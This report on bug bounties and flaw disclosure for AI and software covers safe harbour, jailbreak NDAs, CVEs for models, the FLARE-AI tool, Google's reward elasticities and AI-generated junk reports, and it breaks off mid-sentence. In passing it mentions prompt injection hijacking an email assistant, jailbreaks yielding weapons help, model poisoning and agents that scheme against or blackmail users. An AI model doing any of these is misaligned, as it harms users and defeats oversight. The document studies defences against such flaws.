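Testing an AI system for harmful behaviour often breaks its terms of service, so researchers want a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not take legal action against them if they follow its disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. The difference probably has more to do with how well developed the programmes are than with AI. However, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

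In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Getting a chatbot to produce biased answers, for example, may not count as security research.

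In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictions in their terms of service and support the researcher if somebody else sues. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. This is a serious limit for agents, because an assistant may use an MCP server that belongs to another firm that has made no such promise. GitHub's bounty terms address part of this problem. Before GitHub passes details of a report to an affected third party, it obtains the third party's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher.

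Non-disclosure agreements restrict what researchers may say about their findings. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, quote the terms of the two private programmes for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may tell that company.

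Publishing a jailbreak could help somebody build a weapon before the company blocks it. This reason for secrecy weakens once the company has fixed the flaw, and it doesn't apply to private warnings to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers notify governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix.

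Anthropic already accepts similar terms elsewhere. Its unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks requires no agreement. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's general disclosure policy, which CyberScoop quotes, also supports publication and asks only to coordinate the timing. Anthropic may regard biology as more dangerous, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because the cyber programme followed the US government's reported suspension of access to Fable 5.

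### One flaw, several vendors

Suppose the email assistant runs on another company's model. A hunter who hijacks the assistant with hidden text could report the flaw to the assistant's maker, which can restrict the sending tool, or to the model's developer, which can train the model to resist such text. Other products built on the same model may have the same weakness, and the hunter probably doesn't know which ones. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either pass relevant reports to the model's developer or name the developer and point researchers to its policy.

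Software companies can use the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities to warn everyone at once, but most flaws in AI models are not listed there. OpenAI's CVE policy, published in November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour. OpenAI also generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. A fault that lets an attacker hijack a coding agent installed on the user's computer might therefore get an entry, while a similar fault in an assistant that runs on OpenAI's servers generally would not.

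NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against issuing CVE entries for models. It says that an entry should help users find and fix a specific flaw, whereas every model is open to hostile prompts. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection, which works as designed while the application around it fails to check what it passes on. It allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because that defect belongs to a particular file. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the catalogue, heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance and had concluded that most problems arise in applications.

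The case for giving an agent its own CVE entry is mostly persuasive. If an assistant will send mail to any address, its maker can fix that fault whatever model the assistant uses. But a company that excludes flaws on its own servers from CVE entries will usually not create one. Its users may lose little, because they have nothing to install. Other companies with the same design miss a warning, especially when the vendor pays the bounty and publishes no advisory.

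### Shared reporting and FLARE-AI

Proposals for a common system predate the survey. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on when to publish, to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. Organisers tested the idea that year with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Each participant received a description of the model's purpose and had to submit statistically valid evidence of a flaw, and an independent panel settled disputes. A bug hunter whose attack works one time in ten could meet that standard by reporting enough runs. The event showed that such a process can operate for a few days with volunteers, but it did not show whether companies would fix the flaws found.

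According to Piao and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain, for instance from an assistant's maker to the model's developer.

Several of the same researchers then built a tool, after first comparing 12 existing reporting systems (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and most asked for little more than the model's name. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, because the same model may run in a website, a programming interface and another company's product.

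With FLARE-AI, a reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending evidence of such material may be a crime, so the tool takes no report in those cases and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can download it or choose developers, security agencies and incident databases to receive it, and the tool doesn't store a copy.

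The developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. Those sessions led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether people report more flaws or companies fix them sooner with the form.

Uptake of FLARE-AI was also limited at its launch in July. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a demonstration version that delivers reports to only a few organisations. One is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws affecting several vendors since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review FLARE-AI reports and contact affected companies where warranted,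 and will be able to issue CVE numbers. This could give some agent flaws a public record even if the vendor would not have created one.

FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send but doesn't help companies assess them. If a bug hunter sends twelve companies an attack that works only some of the time, each may have to run it dozens of times, and a company that excludes jailbreaks can still ignore the ones it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks by a common standard, set a deadline before publication, pay rewards from a developer-supplied fund and publish how long fixes take. Developers would have to agree to fund the clearinghouse and accept its grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect some would rather not have a written record of a danger, because a plaintiff could later use it to argue negligence.

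### The case for wider bounties

Bias bounties were an early attempt to pay people for finding problems other than security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identifies five programmes launched between 2021 and 2024, all run as contests with deadlines. Total prizes, where published, ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter ran the first, giving participants a week to find harms in the software that cropped images for previews. Judges used a published scoring scheme, which let them compare very different submissions without tracing each one to a fault in the code. But the scheme gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups. Twitter had also already studied the software and partly withdrawn it, so the contest carried little risk for the company.

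The Effective Altruism Forum post argues for a permanent and much broader bounty programme. Its main argument is that a careful company's internal tests will catch the obvious dangers, so any later harm will probably come from flaws those tests missed. Ordinary users may find such flaws by accident, and a reward gives them a reason to report them. The post proposes paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and isn't simply the user's mistake, including agents that scheme against their users, for example by blackmail. It also calls for larger rewards for the worst dangers, published examples of accepted and rejected reports, and easier entry to the private programmes.

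The most contentious suggestion is to lower OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold drastically, perhaps to a single case, on the grounds that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. That is a good reason to want the report, but a single success gives staff little to test a fix against, and checking an attack that rarely works can take hundreds of runs. A related suggestion is that language models could grade submissions, which would save labour, though somebody would still have to check the grader. A company could also pay a small sum for a well-documented single case and the full reward only if staff reproduce it.

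The post doesn't estimate what any of this would cost or how much harm it would prevent. It recommends that the companies study how much their safety bounties help, because the programmes may make a "negligible difference".

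## Payment records and a reward increase at Google

Most companies with bug bounty programmes publish only a yearly total of rewards, which reveals little about what they got for the money. Google's researchers have gone further by comparing the flaws that hunters reported before and after July 2024, when the company sharply raised the rewards in its main bounty programme.

### What the yearly totals contain

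Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. About $890,000 of the 2025 total, or 5%, went to people who found flaws in AI products. Of this, the dedicated AI programme that opened in October paid $390,000 according to heise online, or $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole sum to the programme, but this is probably a mistake, because Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a Tokyo hacking event that paid over $400,000 for AI flaws in April, before the programme existed.

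The invitation-only Tokyo event produced more than 70 reports, which earned an average of about $5,700 each. In the first year of its AI bounties, which began in late 2023, Google received over 150 reports from the public and paid just over $55,000, or less than $370 per report. Google (2025) gives both figures. The gap probably comes more from who took part than from the products, since Google invites proven bug hunters to its events and the public average includes many reports that earned nothing.

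Microsoft paid more than $20 million in the year to June 2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. A Russian news report, *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026), adds that the company confirmed 2,531 reports, which works out at roughly $7,900 each. Neither account separates AI flaws from the rest. The closest figure is for Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, a contest on its cloud and AI products, which paid out $2.3 million. Hunters submitted nearly 700 possible flaws, more than 80 of which had a high impact, according to Security.NL's *Microsoft keert 2,3 miljoen dollar uit tijdens Zero Day Quest*.

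Most companies spend far less. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reports that programmes on HackerOne paid $81 million in the year to June 2025, an average of almost $42,000 per active programme. The 100 largest accounted for $51 million. This implies that there were about 1,900 programmes and that those outside the top 100 paid around $16,000 on average. Reports of prompt injection rose by 540%, but without a starting number this could mean a rise from 5 to 32 or from 500 to 3,200.

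Participants in Anthropic's private programme for universal jailbreaks sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a count of successful jailbreaks would have to come from the company.

### Reports that led to fixes

One in six of Google's first AI reports, or roughly 25, led to a change. If Google's $55,000 went mainly to those, it paid around $2,200 for each. Google doesn't say how many of the improvements closed off a route of attack, as a list of approved recipients does for the email assistant, and how many only taught a model to resist a particular wording.

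The other five in six reports may still have had value. Google says many hunters were finding flaws it had excluded, such as jailbreaks. Its staff may also have failed to reproduce some real attacks.

Anthropic (2026) publishes similar figures for its use of its own AI models to find flaws in other people's open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 629, or 12%. That share is close to Google's one in six, but for a different reason. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and confirmed 94%, so most of the unpatched findings are probably real flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The number of patches will rise, since some of the reports are recent. A company that counts only the valid reports it receives could still have most of those flaws in its product.

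### Google's reward increase

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive services ("Tier 0") from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least important services unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, analysed 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted only distinct flaws that Google's reviewers had accepted as vulnerabilities, and left out those from special events and grants. All of the study's authors worked at Google, and the data are private.

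The comparison group was two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. The published rewards in these programmes did not change during the study, and 199 researchers reported 367 flaws to them. The analysis stops at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and more hunters began using AI tools.

The simplest test is to compare the average number of flaws per month before and after the increase. But if the programme was already growing, the later average would be higher even without the increase. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards. If the higher rewards had an immediate effect, the second line should start above where the first ends, and the height of that step is the estimated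 effect.

This method assumes that without the increase the count would have passed smoothly through July. It can't separate the effect of the increase from that of anything else that happened in the same month. It also suits hard flaws poorly, because a hunter may need months to find one and the count might climb gradually instead of jumping. Wang and colleagues also tested for a change in the slope of the line and found no clear one.

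### More of the best flaws

The total number of flaws rose from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, an increase of 37%, compared with 11% in the comparison programmes. The estimated jump in July was 10 flaws a month, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. Higher rewards may therefore have had no effect on the total.

A second check further weakens the overall result. Flaws in Google's cloud products made up about 40% of the main programme's reports. In October 2024 Google moved them into a separate programme with similarly high rewards, and the announcement may have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud flaws, the total no longer rose. Another possible reason, they suggest, is that a large grant in December drew some of the best hunters away from the main programme.

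The reward increase had a clearer effect on Tier 0 flaws, with hunters finding 3 more a month. Going by the shares that Wang and colleagues report, they went from finding about one every three months to more than three a month. The estimated jump was 2.3 a month, and a result that strong would occur only about 3% of the time if the increase had made no difference. This is the study's best evidence that paying more caused hunters to find more, and the result held when the cloud flaws were excluded.

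Google's reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as "high merit". Flaws with this label rose from 1.50 a month in the 18 months before the reward increase (27 flaws) to 4.67 a month in the six months after it (28 flaws). These numbers are small, and the estimated jump falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The label also depends partly on how well a report is written, so hunters may have earned it more often partly by taking more care over their write-ups. The reviewers presumably knew about the new rewards too, which may have affected their labelling.

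Flaws of high or critical severity rose by 55%, but the evidence of a sudden increase in July was weak. Since a company cares most about severe flaws, the reward increase looks less successful by this measure than by the other two.

The number of new hunters per month stayed about the same, but experienced hunters shifted to the most valuable targets, and a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues distinguish professional hunters, who choose targets for the money, from incidental ones, who find a flaw while using a product and report it for other reasons. A higher maximum reward would mainly affect the professionals.

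Very few of the productive newcomers came from Google's other programmes, so some may have come from other companies' programmes. In that case, those companies lost part of what Google gained. By the time OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, several rivals had already raised theirs, so OpenAI might have to pay more to get the response Google got in 2024.

### Working out the elasticity

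Economists measure a response to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% rise in rewards brings 10% more flaws. For high-merit flaws, the average reward rose from $5,064 to $13,017:

change in flaws found = (4.67 − 1.50) / 1.50 = 211%

change in average reward = (13,017 − 5,064) / 5,064 = 157%

elasticity = 211 / 157 = 1.34

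The table gives the same calculation for other groups of flaws in the main programme, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

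Wang and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of 7.24 for Tier 0 flaws, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The estimate is high partly because there were so few such flaws before the increase.

The interval for high-merit flaws is wide enough to affect a company's budget. At the lower end, doubling the reward would bring 36% more flaws, and at the upper end more than six times as many. The method of calculation also matters when changes are this large. Percentages measured from the starting values give an elasticity of 1.34, while the ratio of the logarithms, which treats rises and falls symmetrically, gives 1.20.

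A more serious problem is that these elasticities use the average reward Google paid, which depends on the flaws hunters found as well as on the published prices. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% although the published rewards stayed about the same. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme's average must also come from the greater number of valuable flaws. The elasticity with respect to published prices was therefore probably higher than the overall figure of 0.21.

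A company might find the cost of each additional flaw more useful than the elasticity. Google paid about $7,600 a month for high-merit flaws before the increase (1.50 × $5,064) and about $60,700 afterwards. The extra $53,100 bought 3.17 more flaws a month, at around $16,800 each. That is more than the new average reward because Google also paid the higher price for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. Each additional flaw cost even more if some of the rise would have happened without the higher rewards.

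### Why hunters on HackerOne responded less

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), found that higher bounties brought few extra reports. It used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included over 50,000 valid reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and the study estimated the elasticity of reports to bounty size at between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, doubling the bounty would bring that programme less than one extra report a month. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hunters care mostly about other things, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies.

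Google's overall elasticity was 0.21, so the two studies nearly agree when all flaws are counted together. They seem to conflict only when one compares HackerOne's ordinary reports with Google's best ones. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367, and hunters probably find many flaws at that price with automatic scanners, so each additional report takes almost no extra work. Someone searching for a way into Google's most sensitive services may work for months without finding one, so the size of the reward matters more.

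Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of severity, and they expect that this made their estimate too low. Severe flaws earn more and take longer to find. If a programme pays a large bounty for one severe flaw, the data show a month of high pay and few reports, even if nobody would have found the flaw without the promise of high pay. Google's large reward increase allowed Wang and colleagues to follow one programme through the change and to look at valuable flaws separately.

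HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to the size of the reward and that the best hunters respond more, which fits what happened at Google. A low elasticity across all hunters is therefore a poor guide for a company that needs the few who can find its worst flaws.

### Bounties compared with salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known comparison of bounty programmes with hired staff, examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, an average of $1,158, and Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or $3,000 each. Reports from the programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

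SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658 for flaws that affected the browsers' public releases. A developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, assuming a salary of $100,000 and overheads of 50%. For about the cost of one developer, Google learned of 371 flaws in its public releases, while its most productive internal researcher found 263.

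This was a good bargain, though the sums cover only rewards, and Google's staff still had to check and fix each flaw. Sridhar and Ng cite a later analysis that put the average programme at $85,000 a year for 156 flaws, but they note that it also omitted the cost of sorting reports. Employees can also do things that bounty hunters can't, such as reviewing a design before anyone writes the code. Google's 2025 rewards would pay for 114 developers at the $150,000 a year the study assumed, so the choice is no longer between a bounty programme and a single hire.

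Wang and colleagues leave open whether hunters find flaws that a company's own staff would have missed. The cost comparison depends on the answer. If Google's engineers would have found most of the 371 Chrome flaws a few weeks later, Google paid for a few weeks' less exposure. The bounties were worth far more if the engineers would have missed those flaws for years.

### What a count says about the flaws that remain

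If hunters report 30 flaws in the email assistant one year and 10 the next, the company may have fixed most of the flaws, or the hunters may have stopped looking. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median is four. They attribute this to the easy flaws running out. At Google, the number of Tier 0 and high-merit flaws tapered off in late 2025, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such flaws may have become harder to find. Several other companies had also raised their rewards by then, so the best hunters may have been working elsewhere.

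Low counts may also mean that some hunters are selling the flaws they find to criminals. In Sridhar and Ng's main model, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. They may be better defended, but a flaw in a bank's software is also easier to make money from. Hunters who find flaws in an AI agent that can make payments would face the same temptation to sell them.

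*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, criticises earlier work for measuring a programme's value mainly by the number of flaws reported. A report is worth most when a criminal would otherwise have found the flaw first, but a simple count doesn't show how often that is the case. Duplicate reports give some indication, because if two hunters find the same flaw independently, a criminal could probably find it too.

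Duplicate reports can also help a company estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of hunters finds 40 flaws in the email assistant and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the groups have found 70, leaving about 30. If they had only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 1,000. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

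The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, or if the groups search in the same way. Both conditions are likely now. Google receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 and connects the rise with AI tools, and hunters who use the same model may keep finding and missing the same flaws. However, the flaws that everybody finds are easy targets for an attacker with the same tools. Anthropic has seen more rediscovery as models improve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that this is one reason Anthropic will publish serious flaws in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, starting with reports sent in January 2027.

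### From web software to agents

Google's reward increase did not test how bounty hunters looking for AI flaws respond to higher rewards, because Google handled AI bounties within its abuse programme until October 2025. Wang and colleagues used that programme as one of their two comparisons because its rewards had not changed. High-merit flaws in the comparison programmes increased in 2025, mostly because Google had added AI products to the abuse programme. New products can therefore attract excellent reports without a reward increase like the one in July 2024.

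This makes sense if new products have more easy flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a simulation of the market for undisclosed flaws, built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, in which bounties helped most with less mature software. Google's sensitive services had been open to bounty hunters for over a decade, and by 2024 the remaining flaws were probably so hard to find that only a large reward justified the search. For a new agent, a modest reward may be enough at first, and a large one could mostly buy more reports of flaws many people would have found anyway. Large rewards become easier to justify as the easy attacks stop working.

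A count of flaws is also less meaningful for an agent. Wang and colleagues could count distinct flaws because Google's staff traced each report to an underlying problem in a product. For the email assistant, a hundred hostile wordings might count as one flaw or a hundred, depending on the company's rule for duplicates. An elasticity calculated from those reports would measure how many more wordings a higher reward attracts, which has little to do with how hard the assistant is to hijack.

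Payment records also leave out failed attempts, which are more useful evidence about an agent than successful ones. Suppose hunters send the email assistant 1,000 hostile emails and none of them works. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who sends another 1,000 emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company would need records of far more failures to show that an assistant is safe from a persistent attacker, and hunters have no reason to report failures because they earn nothing for them.

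## AI-written reports and the economics of sorting them

A company pays bounties only for valid reports, but its staff have to read all of them. Reports used to take work to write, because a hunter had to understand the software, reproduce the flaw and explain what an attacker could do with it. Bugcrowd argues that language models have made a convincing report almost free to write without making it any cheaper to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding.

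### curl before and after its bounty

Stenberg founded and leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its bug bounty opened in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. By late 2024 the project had received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes.

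In 2025 the share of reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By the middle of that year about a fifth of all reports were obviously AI-written nonsense. Some named functions that don't exist or included records of crashes that never happened. These reports were long and fluent, so they took much longer to refute. Three or four of the seven people on the security team read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team spends 20 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid and 60 hours when 5% are. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

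Stenberg ended curl's bounty on 31 January 2026 and thought the money was a big part of the problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year, so something besides money must have made curl different.

Later events also count against money as the main cause. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl moved its reports to GitHub, found the reporting tool there inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the people who sent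 them, but Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg's view that better AI tools were the main reason. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same change.

The curl case is therefore weak evidence that ending a bounty improves reports, but better evidence that outsiders may keep reporting without one. According to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid for them. In October it fixed its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023.

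The good reports were harder to cope with than the bad ones, because the team had to act on them. In July, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) announced a further change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. From 26 October, hunters post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help check and fix them, and only the more serious ones stay private. Attackers can read the public reports too, but he accepts that risk because the flaws are minor, and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

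### How Bugcrowd, GitHub and Google responded

In March 2026 Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. It attributed the growth to beginners submitting unchecked AI output, automated systems sending near-identical reports in bulk, and some security firms that appeared to be sending thin reports from several accounts to train their own AI systems on Bugcrowd's verdicts. Lower bounties would not deter those firms, because a rejected report is as useful to them for training as a paid one.

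Bugcrowd banned accounts that submit reports in bulk and began suspending those that send ten invalid reports in a row through careless automation. In May it started requiring proof of identity from anyone who submits to the bounty programmes it manages. It also limits how many open reports an account with a poor record can have. Newcomers can still build a record in unpaid disclosure programmes without proving who they are. Bugcrowd announced these measures as it introduced them, so the announcements can't show whether the queue shrank.

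GitHub allows AI tools but holds researchers responsible for checking the results. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of every flaw. Its queue was still growing in July, when GitHub (2026) split its programme in two. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public rewards fell by at least half. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while researchers in a permanent invitation-only group earn $30,000 or more. Reports filed before 27 July kept the old terms, which gave hunters a reason to add to the queue before that date.

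Google has shifted bug bounty money from common flaws to difficult ones. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory error in Chrome is now $500, with more for a hunter who shows that an attacker can reach and exploit it. Some Chrome rewards are a tenth of what they were. A complete series of exploits that breaks through Chrome's defences still earns up to $250,000, and the maximum for Android rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, so the cuts don't mean it finds outside researchers less useful. The new rewards fit its earlier study, in which higher pay drew experienced hunters to the most valuable targets.

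Lower rewards in one programme do not reduce the burden on others. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has paused new reports, much as Google's open-source programme did in October.

### Whether AI can sort the reports

AI might also check the reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could judge the validity of reports published on HackerOne from their text. Of the 9,942 reports collected, 1,400 were invalid. On a test sample of about a fifth of the reports, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, compared with 86% for calling every report valid, and it caught only 28% of the invalid ones.

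The models did better when the researchers gave them a list of common reasons for rejection. Newer models should also do better, especially if they can run an attack instead of judging a description of it. Published reports are an unusual sample, since most programmes reject far more than one report in seven.

The study is also relevant to Bugcrowd's practice of giving more freedom to hunters with good records. Zheng and colleagues compared very similar reports that had received different verdicts and found that reviewers tended to favour the hunter with the higher reputation. Sorting by reputation saves time, but a newcomer who reports a real flaw may wait longer and get a less favourable review.

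### A model of the race for a flaw

Entry rules such as identity checks reduce the number of reports but also put off some capable hunters. Immunefi, a bounty platform, allows new researchers one report a day until they have earned a payment. Cantina, another platform, takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam. Triagers rejected reports of leaked private keys from the security firm GitGuardian because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

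Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model when such rules benefit the company whose product the hunters are testing. They start from a 2024 model by Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang, in which hunters and attackers race to find the same severe flaw. If an attacker wins, the company suffers damage. If a hunter wins, the company pays a bounty and the attackers get nothing. Oyama and colleagues add the cost of sorting reports and the cost to hunters of taking part. The company's expected cost is

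*C* = *K* × (*m* × *a* × *D* + *n* × *h* × *p*) + *β* × *n* × *e*

The first term in the brackets is damage, the second is bounties, and the last part of the formula is sorting. The table gives the base case, in arbitrary units of money and effort.

| Symbol | Meaning | Before the rules | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | Chance that a severe flaw remains at release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *m* | Number of attackers | 10 | 10 |
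| *a* | Chance that a given attacker finds the flaw first | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| *D* | Damage if an attacker finds it first | 30 | 30 |
| *n* | Number of expert hunters | 25.81 | 8.79 |
| *h* | Chance that a given hunter finds the flaw first | 0.0169 | 0.0230 |
| *p* | Bounty for a severe flaw | 20.46 | 20.46 |
| *e* | Search effort of each hunter | 0.358 | 0.418 |
| *β* | Cost of sorting the reports that one unit of effort produces | varies | same |

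A hunter's chance of winning depends on effort compared with that of all the rivals:

*h* = (*s* − 1) × *e* / ( *s* × [ (*n* − 1) × *e* + *m* × *f* ] )

Here *f* is the effort of each attacker and *s* is the total number of searchers, *n* + *m*. The formula for an attacker's chance, *a*, has the same form with the roles swapped. Everyone chooses the effort that gives the best return, and effort gets more expensive as they put in more.

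Hunters join as long as the expected reward, minus the cost of their effort, covers the cost of taking part. If the platform raises that cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750, for example by demanding a more elaborate proof, some hunters leave. The rest then face fewer rivals, so their prospects improve until taking part is just worthwhile again. The number of experts falls from 25.81 to 8.79 (the model allows fractions of a hunter). Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder, but their total effort still falls from 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers don't use the platform, so they don't bear the higher cost, and they also search harder because they face less competition.

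### Where the rules start to pay

With these values, expected damage rises from about 8.6 to 12.2 and bounties fall from about 4.5 to 2.1. If sorting is free (*β* = 0), the company's total cost rises by 1.177. Sorting costs 9.25 × *β* before the rules and 3.68 × *β* after them, so the overall change is

change in cost = 1.177 − 5.576 × *β*

At a burden of 0.20, the rules leave the company only 0.062 worse off. The company breaks even at *β* = 1.177 / 5.576, or about 0.211. Above that, the rules save more in sorting than they add in damage, and at 0.40 the company is 1.053 better off.

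A company's accounts don't show *β*, but the threshold implies a ratio of sorting costs to bounties. At the threshold of 0.211, the company spends about 1.95 on sorting before the rules, or 44% of what it pays in bounties. By this rough measure, curl was well past the threshold in 2025. It received about two reports a week, which took some 300 hours a year to sort at three hours each. At $50 an hour, that cost about as much as all the rewards paid from late 2024 to the end of the bounty, which came to about $16,000. curl's volunteers also had a stronger reason to cut back than the model's company, because an outside fund paid the bounties and most of the damage from a missed flaw would have fallen on curl's users.

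The more damage a flaw would do to a company, the higher the sorting cost must be to justify the rules. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the damage to 10, this threshold fell to 0.118. With damage of 200, the threshold rose to 1.92, though the rules then drove out every expert at the old bounty.

A platform could easily miss the harm. The average hunter's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% after the rules, so the platform's figures on success per hunter improve while attackers win more of the races. A company can run a partial check with its own records. The rules have helped if

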